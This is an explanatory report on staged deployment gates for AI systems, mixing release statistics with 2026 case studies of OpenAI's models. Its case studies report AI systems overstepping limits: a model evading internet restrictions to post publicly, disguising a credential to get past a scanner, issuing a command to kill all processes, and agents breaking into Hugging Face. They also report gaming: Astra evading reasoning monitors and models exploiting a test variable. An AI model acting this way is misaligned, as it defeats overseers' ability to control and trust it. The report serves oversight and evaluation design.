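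Under the amendment rule, the company can tighten a criterion at any time. If it loosens one after a stage has opened, it must record the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved the change, and run the stage again from the beginning. These requirements will probably deter the product team from asking to loosen a criterion unless it is wrong.

Speed and savings on wages remain should-meet criteria. The company can use them to decide whether the assistant is worth the effort, but only after the assistant has met every condition in the table.

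### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its Critical threshold for cybersecurity more than a year before any of its models met it. Under the 2025 framework, a model meets the threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits, whether minor or severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) A model also meets the threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

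This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which OpenAI must have stronger safeguards. The description is specific enough to rule out most models, but "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. OpenAI reduces some of this ambiguity with automated tests, setting "indicative thresholds" for them beforehand. A score above a test's threshold suggests that the model may have reached the dangerous level. The final decision also involves OpenAI's "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

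The first unclear result came in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent. OpenAI deserves credit for acting because Astra might have crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof that it had.

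On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is much better evidence of the ability the threshold describes.

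The decision to release the model depended on a different question, whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reported these results without the additional protections it uses in the released product:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests disguised to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 56% | 0% |
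| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |

Astra did far better than its predecessor on all three. But OpenAI gave no pass mark for any of them in its framework, its posts of 7 and 18 August or its announcement of 1 September, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra improved enough.

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get through at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring should catch some that the model doesn't refuse. A pass mark should still specify how many attempts the attacker gets, because a refusal rate of 91.5% might be plenty against a curious teenager but far too low against a patient criminal.

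OpenAI built the second test, which it calls a honeypot, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity evaluation those agents had been running and planted an easier target in the surrounding equipment. A model that couldn't solve its task honestly could cheat by attacking that target. Astra never attacked it, although it solved only 1.3% of the tasks. OpenAI couldn't have set a pass mark for this test before July, but it could have published one before testing Astra.

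A zero on the honeypot test is weak evidence about other situations because, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, the test covers only two planted services during unusually hard tasks. The 19% in the bottom row came mostly from low-stakes cases, and OpenAI believes its other controls would have stopped many of them. That rate may be acceptable for such cases, but nobody outside OpenAI could say whether a result of 30% would have stopped the release.

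OpenAI's stated standard was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It doesn't specify how likely such an event may remain after the safeguards are in place, or how certain OpenAI has to be. Two honest reviewers could read the rule correctly, look at the same test results, and still disagree about whether the risk was sufficiently small.

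Critics raised this problem when the framework came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the safeguard standard for High, the level below Critical, "super vague" and says it's unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework gave even less guidance for Critical models. Its examples of safeguards and tests cover only High models, and it required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified suitable protections. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But on 18 August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it.

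Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads "specified". It stopped some work on Astra and let other work continue under stricter controls. The company could argue that those controls were the specification. A critic could answer that OpenAI wrote them in a hurry, for a model it already had and wanted to release. OpenAI said in its September announcement that the protections must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model for serious attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are sensible, but they don't specify how robust or rapid the protections must be.

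OpenAI may well have had pass marks that it didn't publish. Its framework calls for staff to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which is what a criterion needs. If the company had published those thresholds and the dates they were set, even after the launch, outsiders could have checked whether the results met them and whether anyone had changed them.

### Fixed criteria or flexible ones

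The best argument for flexibility is that nobody can write a criterion for a danger they haven't thought of. A list of conditions written for OpenAI's agents before July would probably not have covered what they did to Hugging Face. A company that released a model because it had met every item on such a list would be following its rules while ignoring danger it had seen.

Fixed tests also become unreliable over time, and OpenAI has retired two of them. In one, models had to pick out the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target, and OpenAI treated a score of 30% as a warning sign. Models weren't supposed to know how many of the five would bind, but some unfinished versions worked it out from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". In the other, models designed DNA sequences and a prediction program graded them. OpenAI worried that a model could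 raise its score by copying the program's mistakes without getting better at biology.

Even a sound test has no obvious pass mark. OpenAI calls setting a threshold "difficult" for three of its new biology tests. It chose provisional figures after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them. Publishing a number can make such a guess look like a scientific finding. Astra scored on the safe side of all three thresholds.

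These are good reasons to add criteria and replace broken tests, but much weaker reasons to leave the standard open until the results arrive. The people who decide usually want to launch, so they're more likely to use their freedom to excuse a bad result than to question a good one. This can happen without bad faith, as when OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model with a detector that fell short of the company's own estimate of what real use would need.

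Astra's release included a similar trade-off. Developers monitor a reasoning model partly by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told the models to follow an odd rule, such as alternating capital and small letters, in chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

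OpenAI decided that Astra's better behaviour in other tests justified releasing it anyway. That may have been right, since a model that seldom misbehaves needs less watching. But the tests of its behaviour are harder to trust if the model is better at hiding things. In Cooper's terms, OpenAI treated monitorability as a should-meet criterion, meaning that strengths elsewhere could offset a poor result. It now says it will not accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. That limit would be a proper must-meet criterion if OpenAI published it before testing the next model.

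OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its 30 November proposal for industry-wide standards, is a partial step in that direction. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, as a common measure of model capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

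A shared number such as perplexity would make it harder for each developer to decide for itself when a model has reached a threshold. But according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

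Another option is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI said in November that it had started using them. A safety case can combine evidence that no single score would capture, so it suits dangers that are hard to measure. It has the same weakness as any judgement made after the results, unless its writers state at the start which findings would defeat the argument.

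The most sensible compromise is to fix the standard and let the tests change under rules. OpenAI's handling of its two retired biology tests comes close to this. It began working on replacements before it tested Astra, explained what was wrong with the old tests and still reported Astra's scores on them, so readers can check that it didn't drop them to hide a bad result. Astra scored 0% on the protein test, against a warning level of 30%. Developers can also publish the measure and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, which makes it harder to train a model to pass.

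## How much a small stage can prove

The telephone company could tolerate ten serious errors in 100,000 requests but allows only four, to leave a margin for chance. The margin it needs depends on the sample size, and the calculation is simplest when reviewers find no errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose each request has the same small chance, p, of producing a serious error, independently of the others. The chance of n requests without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of 1,000 requests without an error is about 90%, so the company learns almost nothing from such a run about whether the assistant is within its limit.

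A longer clean run is better evidence because a bad system would seldom produce one. Statisticians usually take "seldom" to mean 5% of the time, and solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can rule out only a death rate above 5%.

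The table applies the rule to the assistant, assuming that reviewers find no errors.

| Upper bound on serious errors | How the company checks | Requests the assistant must handle | Days at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Every request, catching every error | 30,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every request, catching half the errors | 60,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% of requests, catching every error | 600,000 | 60 |
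| 1 in 1,000,000 | Every request, catching every error | 3,000,000 | 300 |

The quality of checking matters as much as the amount of traffic. If reviewers miss half the errors, they will detect only one per 20,000 requests from a system at the company's limit, so the company needs twice as many requests. If auditors read only 5% of requests, or 500 a day, they need two months to read 30,000. When a drug study reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

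With 1% of its traffic in a stage, a company of any size would need the 300 days in the bottom row to rule out one error a day at full traffic. At that rate, the stage would have one error every 100 days on average, and the rule of three requires three times that long. For the telephone company, one error a day at full traffic is one in 1,000,000 requests. Shadow mode would supply the necessary three million requests in three days, but checking them at a minute each would occupy 24 clerks for a year. For errors this rare, the company does better to withhold the permission that makes them possible, as it did with refunds.

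The bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. Suppose the old program makes one serious error in 2,000 requests, and the assistant has handled 3,000 without any. The assistant's upper bound is 1 in 1,000, which looks twice as bad as the old program, though the assistant may well be much better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions. They recommend openly stating what one already knows about the likely rate, then combining that with the data. This is good advice for planning but riskier at a gate, because the people who know most about the system are often the ones who want to launch it.

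Sometimes zero cases isn't a realistic result. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in that population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group who didn't take it. Fraud also happened at the telephone company before the assistant arrived, so its fraud criterion compares the assistant with the old program.

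### What a zero-failure gate costs

A gate that allows no failures is easy to explain and needs the smallest sample, but it also rejects many good systems. An assistant that makes one serious error in 20,000 requests has half the error rate the company allows, yet it would average 1.5 errors in a sample of 30,000. The chance that it makes at least one error and fails the gate is 1 − e⁻¹·⁵, or about 78%.

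A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a run with no errors on each attempt, so it will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. A team that knows its system is good will still want to rerun the test after a failure, or explain the error away.

A better remedy is to take a larger sample and allow some failures in it. The 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 if reviewers find one failure, 6.3 if they find two and 9.2 if they find four. Two failures in about 63,000 requests therefore give the same upper bound as none in 30,000. This table shows how often systems of different quality would pass each gate:

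| Gate | True rate 1 in 10,000 | True rate 1 in 20,000 | True rate 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 30,000 requests | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| At most 2 in 63,000 | 5% | 39% | 87% |
| At most 12 in 195,000 | 5% | 81% | Over 99% |
| The company's gate: at most 4 in 100,000, with a second sample after 5 to 15 errors | 6% | 69% | Over 99% |

A developer needs a lot of data to prove that a system is within the limit if its failure rate is only slightly below it. The zero-failure gate rejects nearly half of the systems whose failure rate is one-fifth of the limit, while the gate with 195,000 requests passes almost all of them. At 1% of traffic, collecting the larger sample takes about 20 days, less than half the length of the company's stage.

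The company's second sample also makes the test less strict. A system exactly at the limit would pass about 3% of the time with one sample, but nearly 6% of the time with a second chance. Allowing only three errors in the second sample would lower that to about 4%.

### Looking at the results more than once

The same problem arises whenever a team looks at results repeatedly and can act on any of them. At the 1% stage, the company compares how often customers of the new and old programs write again about a change. If the programs are in fact equally good, a statistical test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of showing a difference if the team runs it once, and a higher chance of showing one at some point if the team repeats the test as results come in.

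If the team runs the test every nine days during the 45-day stage, it looks at the data five times. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that five looks produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time, and ten looks about 19%. Five separate experiments would give 23%, which is higher because each look here includes the earlier data. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* remarks that not looking would take "superhuman willpower or completely chaotic records". Pocock's survey of cancer trials suggests that such looks were common. Of the 40 investigators who replied, 33 analysed results while their trial was running, and of the 38 who answered a question about stopping, 22 had no stopping rule.

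Early results are also unstable. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two identical treatments, each with a 30% chance of success. About 40% of the way through, one treatment had 45 successes among 143 patients and the other had 29, a difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level. At the end the gap was still 16 successes, but with more patients in the trial that was only 4.5 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

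Drug trials deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the false alarms over the whole trial add up to 5%. They usually express the evidence as a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good. Two of the best-known schemes, for five evenly spaced looks, require p-values below these levels:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
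|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is almost impossible to cross early and close to the ordinary 5% test at the end. At look k of five, it requires a difference of 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference), which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last.

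Pocock's method makes it easier to stop a trial early but harder to reach significance if the trial runs to the end. In his example, which compares two drug combinations for lymphoma, the difference at the fifth and last look had a p-value below 0.05 but above his threshold of 0.0158, so he called it "interesting but inconclusive". His method also increases the largest sample a trial might need, by 15% in a three-look example in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, compared with 1.6% under O'Brien–Fleming.

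O'Brien–Fleming is the better choice for deciding to advance. Early data come from few users and a short period, and the company has little to gain by ending its 45-day stage on day nine. *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a SAS manual for statistical software, reports that even Pocock doesn't advocate using his boundary to declare success early, because the results that cross it may not be persuasive enough.

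### Tests that allow constant watching

Both boundaries require the team to decide in advance how many times it will check the results, though later versions let it change the dates. A fixed number of checks suits a committee that meets twice a year, but engineers running a canary release watch a chart that changes every second.

Engineers at Netflix repeatedly ran statistical tests designed to be used only once, hoping to catch faults early. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian simulated this in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) by comparing two identical versions of software, testing at the 5% level after every new pair of observations. In 100 simulations, two standard tests raised 57 and 64 false alarms, while the sequential test that Netflix adopted raised none.

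Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call a p-value "always valid" if it keeps its usual meaning whenever the user chooses to stop. One way to build such a test is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among an endless series of looks at the data. The first look gets about 3.04%, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many times the team looks.

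The drawback is a wider margin of error. Lindon and colleagues use a more efficient formula than this one, but after 10,000 observations its margin is still about twice as wide as that of a single planned test. Since margins shrink with the square root of the sample, the team needs roughly four times the data for the same precision. Netflix has enough data to detect problems quickly even so. In one release, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and Lindon and colleagues detected it in 11 seconds. In another, videos took longer to start, and they detected the delay in 65 seconds. The previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

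The telephone company can't work that fast, because serious errors are rare and clerks have to find them. But it could use a similar test, based on a method the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. The company tracks how many times more probable the assistant's record so far would be if it errs once in 20,000 requests than if it errs once in 10,000. This ratio starts at 1. Every clean request raises it by about one part in 20,000, and every error halves it. The gate opens when the ratio reaches 20. If the assistant's true error rate is 1 in 10,000 or worse, the chance that the ratio *ever* gets that high is at most 1 in 20.

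With no errors, passing under Wald's method takes about 60,000 requests, twice as many as the rule of three requires, and each error adds about 14,000 more. An assistant that errs once in 20,000 requests needs about 195,000 on average. The largest fixed sample in the table above is the same size, but that gate rejects such an assistant about one time in five. Under Wald's method the assistant would eventually pass, and the product team could check the ratio every morning without invalidating the test.

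### Stopping on weaker evidence than advancing

A team can err at a gate by stopping a system that was good enough or by advancing one that wasn't. The first mistake mostly causes delay, and the team can reopen the stage if the alarm turns out to be false. The second exposes more people to a faulty system, and some of the harm may be permanent. A team can therefore reasonably accept more mistakes of the first kind to avoid the second, by requiring less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success.

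Some drug trials require less evidence to flag harm than to flag benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs planned to use a Pocock boundary for serious side effects and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for benefit. At the first look, a difference of 2.37 standard errors would count as a sign of harm, but a sign of benefit would need 4.33. If the drugs did nothing, chance would produce a sign of harm in about one in 110 trials and a sign of benefit in about one in 130,000. The protocol's reason for the looser boundary is that the trial didn't aim to prove harm definitively.

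There is also an ethical argument. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* argues that what researchers might learn cannot justify exposing people to an unfair balance of harms and benefits. Early signs that a treatment works are different, because stopping a trial on them may leave a result too weak to change how doctors practise. The ethical argument is stronger for the telephone company, whose customers never agreed to take part in an experiment.

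But a looser boundary for harm isn't always right. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of ways to shock a heart back into rhythm when the usual shocks have failed, planned one formal test for harm after 450 patients and required very strong evidence, a one-sided p-value below 0.0005. A false alarm in such a trial could deprive patients of a treatment that would have saved them. An AI system that replaces something dangerous may deserve similar caution about stopping, since a mistaken stop sends people back to the danger, whereas the telephone company's old program is only slow and limited.

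The company can also run Wald's ratio in the other direction to watch for harm, comparing an error rate of 1 in 5,000 with 1 in 10,000. Each error doubles the ratio, and each clean request lowers it slightly. If the company stops the stage when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of ever stopping an assistant that is within the limit is at most 5%. Stopping at 10 raises that bound to 10%, but catches an assistant with twice the tolerated error rate about two days sooner on average. With the old program still running, two days of avoidable errors seem worse than a slightly higher risk of an unnecessary pause.

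A good record can delay this alarm. If the assistant makes half the tolerated number of errors for a month and then starts making twice the tolerated number, the ratio will take about seven weeks just to climb back to 1. The company should therefore never let the ratio fall below 1, even though this will cause more false alarms over a long stage.

### What no sample size cures

All of these calculations assume that the sampled requests represent future requests and that each one is a separate piece of evidence. If a newspaper prints a template for complaining about a price rise and 2,000 customers copy it, the assistant will probably handle nearly all of those messages correctly or nearly all of them wrongly, so the company learns little more than it would from one message. A larger and more varied sample helps with that problem, but some harms would not show up in a sample of any size.

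Adding users to a stage doesn't make slow harms appear sooner. If the assistant saves a wrong address, the customer's bills go to a stranger, and the unpaid bills may damage the customer's credit record. The customer may find out a year later, when a bank refuses them a mortgage. With ten times as many customers, there would be ten times as many of these cases, but nobody could see any of them in the first month.

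Dependence also builds up gradually. If a million people use a chatbot every day for ten days, they accumulate more than 27,000 years of use, but none of them has used it for even two weeks. A stage that short can't show what happens to someone who confides in the chatbot every night for six months, or who stops practising a skill because the chatbot has taken it over. The telephone company could become dependent too. At the 1% stage, its clerks still deal with everything the old program can't handle. After two years at full traffic, many of them may have left or forgotten how to do this work, and an error they would once have corrected in an afternoon could last for weeks.

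Adversaries can see the stages and plan around them. A fraudster who discovers how to make the assistant change a stranger's bank details has a reason to wait until after the last gate, because at 1% the trick works on few accounts and using it would alert the company. The failure rate the company measured was accurate for the requests it received, but the fraudster chooses when to send different ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their method for forecasting rare failures against adversaries who adapt or users who find new uses for a model. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, which would keep it closer to what users are asking but wouldn't reveal a trick that nobody had tried yet.

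Other effects appear only at large scale. Under the company's criteria, the share of customers who write again about a change can be up to half a percentage point higher with the assistant than with the old program. At 1% of traffic, that is at most 50 extra messages a day, which the clerks can absorb. At full traffic, it is up to 5,000. If the clerks can't keep up, customers wait longer for an answer, and some write again to ask what has happened, which could lengthen the queue even if the assistant's rate of mistakes stays the same.

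## Measuring what the system does in use

The telephone company's criteria for moving the assistant to the next stage are based on counts of serious errors, repeat messages and fraud. The company can't tell from those counts why the assistant failed, or detect a failure that no criterion covers. It needs a fuller record for that, which it should start keeping in shadow mode as a baseline for later stages.

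### What to record

| Record | In shadow mode | Once the assistant acts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Whether each proposed change was right | Whether the customer's record is still right after the next bill | Harm that takes longer to appear |
| Actions taken with tools | Records the assistant opened and changes it proposed | Every record it opened or changed, in order, and every attempt the permission controls blocked | The reason for the action |
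| Complaints | None, because customers see only the old system's work | Complaints from customers and anyone else affected, matched to the original request | People who don't notice or who give up |
| Random audits | A random sample of proposed changes | A random sample of real changes, whether or not anyone complained | Failures too rare for the sample |
| Automated flags | Flags on proposed changes | Flags on real changes, with a reviewer's verdict on each | Failures the monitor can't recognise |
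| Near misses | Proposed changes that would have done serious harm | Errors that a clerk, a customer or a control caught in time | Cases nobody reports |

Every entry also needs to include the assistant's version and the deployment stage. The company also has to know how many requests the assistant handled, because twelve complaints from 10,000 requests are a much worse sign than twelve from 100,000.

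Near misses are easy to leave out of the measurements because they cause no harm. If the assistant tries to issue a refund and the permission controls block it, no money moves and no customer complains. But the company now knows that the assistant will attempt something outside its job and that only one control prevents it from succeeding. Near misses also tend to be more common than harm, so the company can use them to spot a problem while the stage is still small.

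### Satisfaction and usage

Launch teams usually have plenty of data on satisfaction and usage, but these data are weak evidence of safety. Suppose customers rate the assistant out of five, and those who suffer a serious error give it one star while everyone else gives it five. At the tolerated rate of one error in 10,000 requests, the average rating would be 4.9996. The real drop would be even smaller, because a fraudster who persuaded the assistant to change a stranger's bank details would give it five stars, and most customers would give their rating before they discovered an error.

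Failures can increase usage, since a customer who writes three times to correct one address adds three requests to the total. People may also like answers that are bad for them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, flattered users and did well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. A sudden fall in satisfaction is a good reason to keep the system at its current stage and investigate, but a high satisfaction score shouldn't help it meet a safety criterion.

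### How many false flags for each true one

Clerks can't read a million requests a day, so the company adds a monitor, a second program that flags suspected serious errors for a clerk to check. Suppose it catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That sounds accurate. If the assistant makes one serious error in 10,000 requests, a day at full traffic looks like this:

| | Serious errors | Other requests |
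|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 9,999 |

The clerks face about 111 false flags for each true one. The monitor's *precision*, the share of its flags that are true, is only 0.9%. In general,

precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the failure rate, r is the share of failures the monitor catches and f is its false-alarm rate. At a minute per flag, the day's flags would occupy 21 clerks. Each would read 480 flags and find about four real errors, and a clerk who has just dismissed 100 flags in a row may not look closely at the next. For a failure that happens once in a million requests, there would be about 11,000 false flags for each true one.

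Catching every error would only reduce the ratio from 111 to 100, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce it to 11. One way to cut false alarms is to have a slower, more thorough monitor recheck whatever the first one flags. If the second monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 81 true flags and 100 false ones would reach the clerks each day. But the company would then miss 19 serious errors a day instead of 10, and precision would improve less if both monitors tend to wrongly flag the same messages.

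OpenAI monitors its own models in several layers. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written.

Reviewing the monitor's flags doesn't show which errors it missed. At the 1% stage the clerks check every request anyway, so the company can compare the monitor's flags with theirs before it has to rely on the monitor. But an assistant good enough to pass the gate will make few errors to test the monitor on. If it makes four and the monitor catches all four, the monitor's true catch rate could still be as low as 47%, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three. To get a better estimate, the company can plant known errors in copies of old requests and count how many the monitor catches.

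### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

Even a precise monitor can miss a failure if it judges each action separately. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2026 with an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. The company gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored its use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents that followed.

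One was the public posting of test results mentioned earlier. Staff had told the model to post them only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the test's instructions called for participants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access and posted there. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly took the submission down, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

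In the other case, the model found that other systems had solved the same problem and tried to retrieve their private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after recognising a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again, telling the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result.

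OpenAI paused internal deployment "due to incidents like these". It did not name the person or group that made the decision, or any stop condition written beforehand, so the pause looks like a judgement made after the event. It seems to have been a good one. The company then made four changes before restoring access:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, after finding that its models were worse at this when a session ran long.
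- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no catch rate or pass mark, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so the evidence is modest. The company restored limited access, the same kind of stage it had paused, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

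One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model could reach on its machine. The command timed out before it could run. The damage might have been small, since it would have affected only one machine, but a near miss shouldn't count as less severe just because the command happened to time out.

### Nine days to discover an intrusion

OpenAI published that account on the day it found evidence that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which the company was not watching in the same way. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

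| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents passing messages on an improvised board and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the message board; on-call staff decide the evaluation needn't stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
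| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, and did so four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Chance also played a part, because the 19 July alert concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which was unrelated to how they reached Hugging Face. Investigators made the link after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. The June alert is at least as troubling, because the tool detected a real problem and the people who read the alert let the evaluation continue. OpenAI conceded that, "with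 the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The security tool watched computers and networks. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, but it concentrated them on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest. They weren't running on the main model involved. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any plan that assigns monitoring by expected risk has this weakness, because models whose risk the developer underestimates get too little monitoring.

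OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards because they would have blocked the tasks it wanted to test. But activity can be monitored without being blocked, and OpenAI ran its safeguards in this "observation-only mode" when it later tested Astra with planted targets. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI's existing review model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions it examined.

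In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring of reasoning and actions to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covered all internal use with tools, and in September OpenAI added outside customers' use with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a possible problem, so the target doesn't limit how long a problem could go undetected.

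OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output (inference compute). If monitored work made up half of the company's total computing, monitoring would add about 10% to that total. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the actual share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but a spokesperson said customers wouldn't pay for the internal monitoring. Their work may still be interrupted, as OpenAI warned before Astra's release, though it published no false-alarm rate.

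Some evidence suggests that the wider coverage helped. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, OpenAI credits its monitor with catching this. In July, by contrast, the company learned of the intrusion only after the victim announced it.

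### Checking forecasts against real use

Measurements in use also show how far to trust pre-release tests. Williams and colleagues' simulation did badly at forecasting calculator hacking, but the forecast could be checked because they fixed their method of counting failures in advance and applied the same method after release. A developer that changes its definition of a failure between the test and the launch can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a wrong forecast or from the new definition.

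Williams and colleagues generally forecast failure rates to within a factor of two to five. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to show that a system is just inside a limit. They also compared the simulation with assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of failure, little better than chance, and its average score was no better. It did best where the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in eight of those 11 cases. A developer whose new model is much like the last one may therefore learn little from such a simulation, though the developer can't be sure beforehand that the models are alike.

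Failure rates also changed while a model was in use. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more within one deployment than it differed from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of this variation. A rate measured in the first week of a stage may be wrong by the sixth, so the telephone company should keep auditing after the last gate.

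Simulating the customers as well as the conversation's next reply adds another source of error. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated and real conversations with customer-service agents. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of the real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. An assistant that did well with talkative simulated customers might do badly with someone who types only "wrong address again". Human judges still mistook 15 of 50 simulated conversations for real ones, so individual conversations can look realistic even when the overall mix is wrong.

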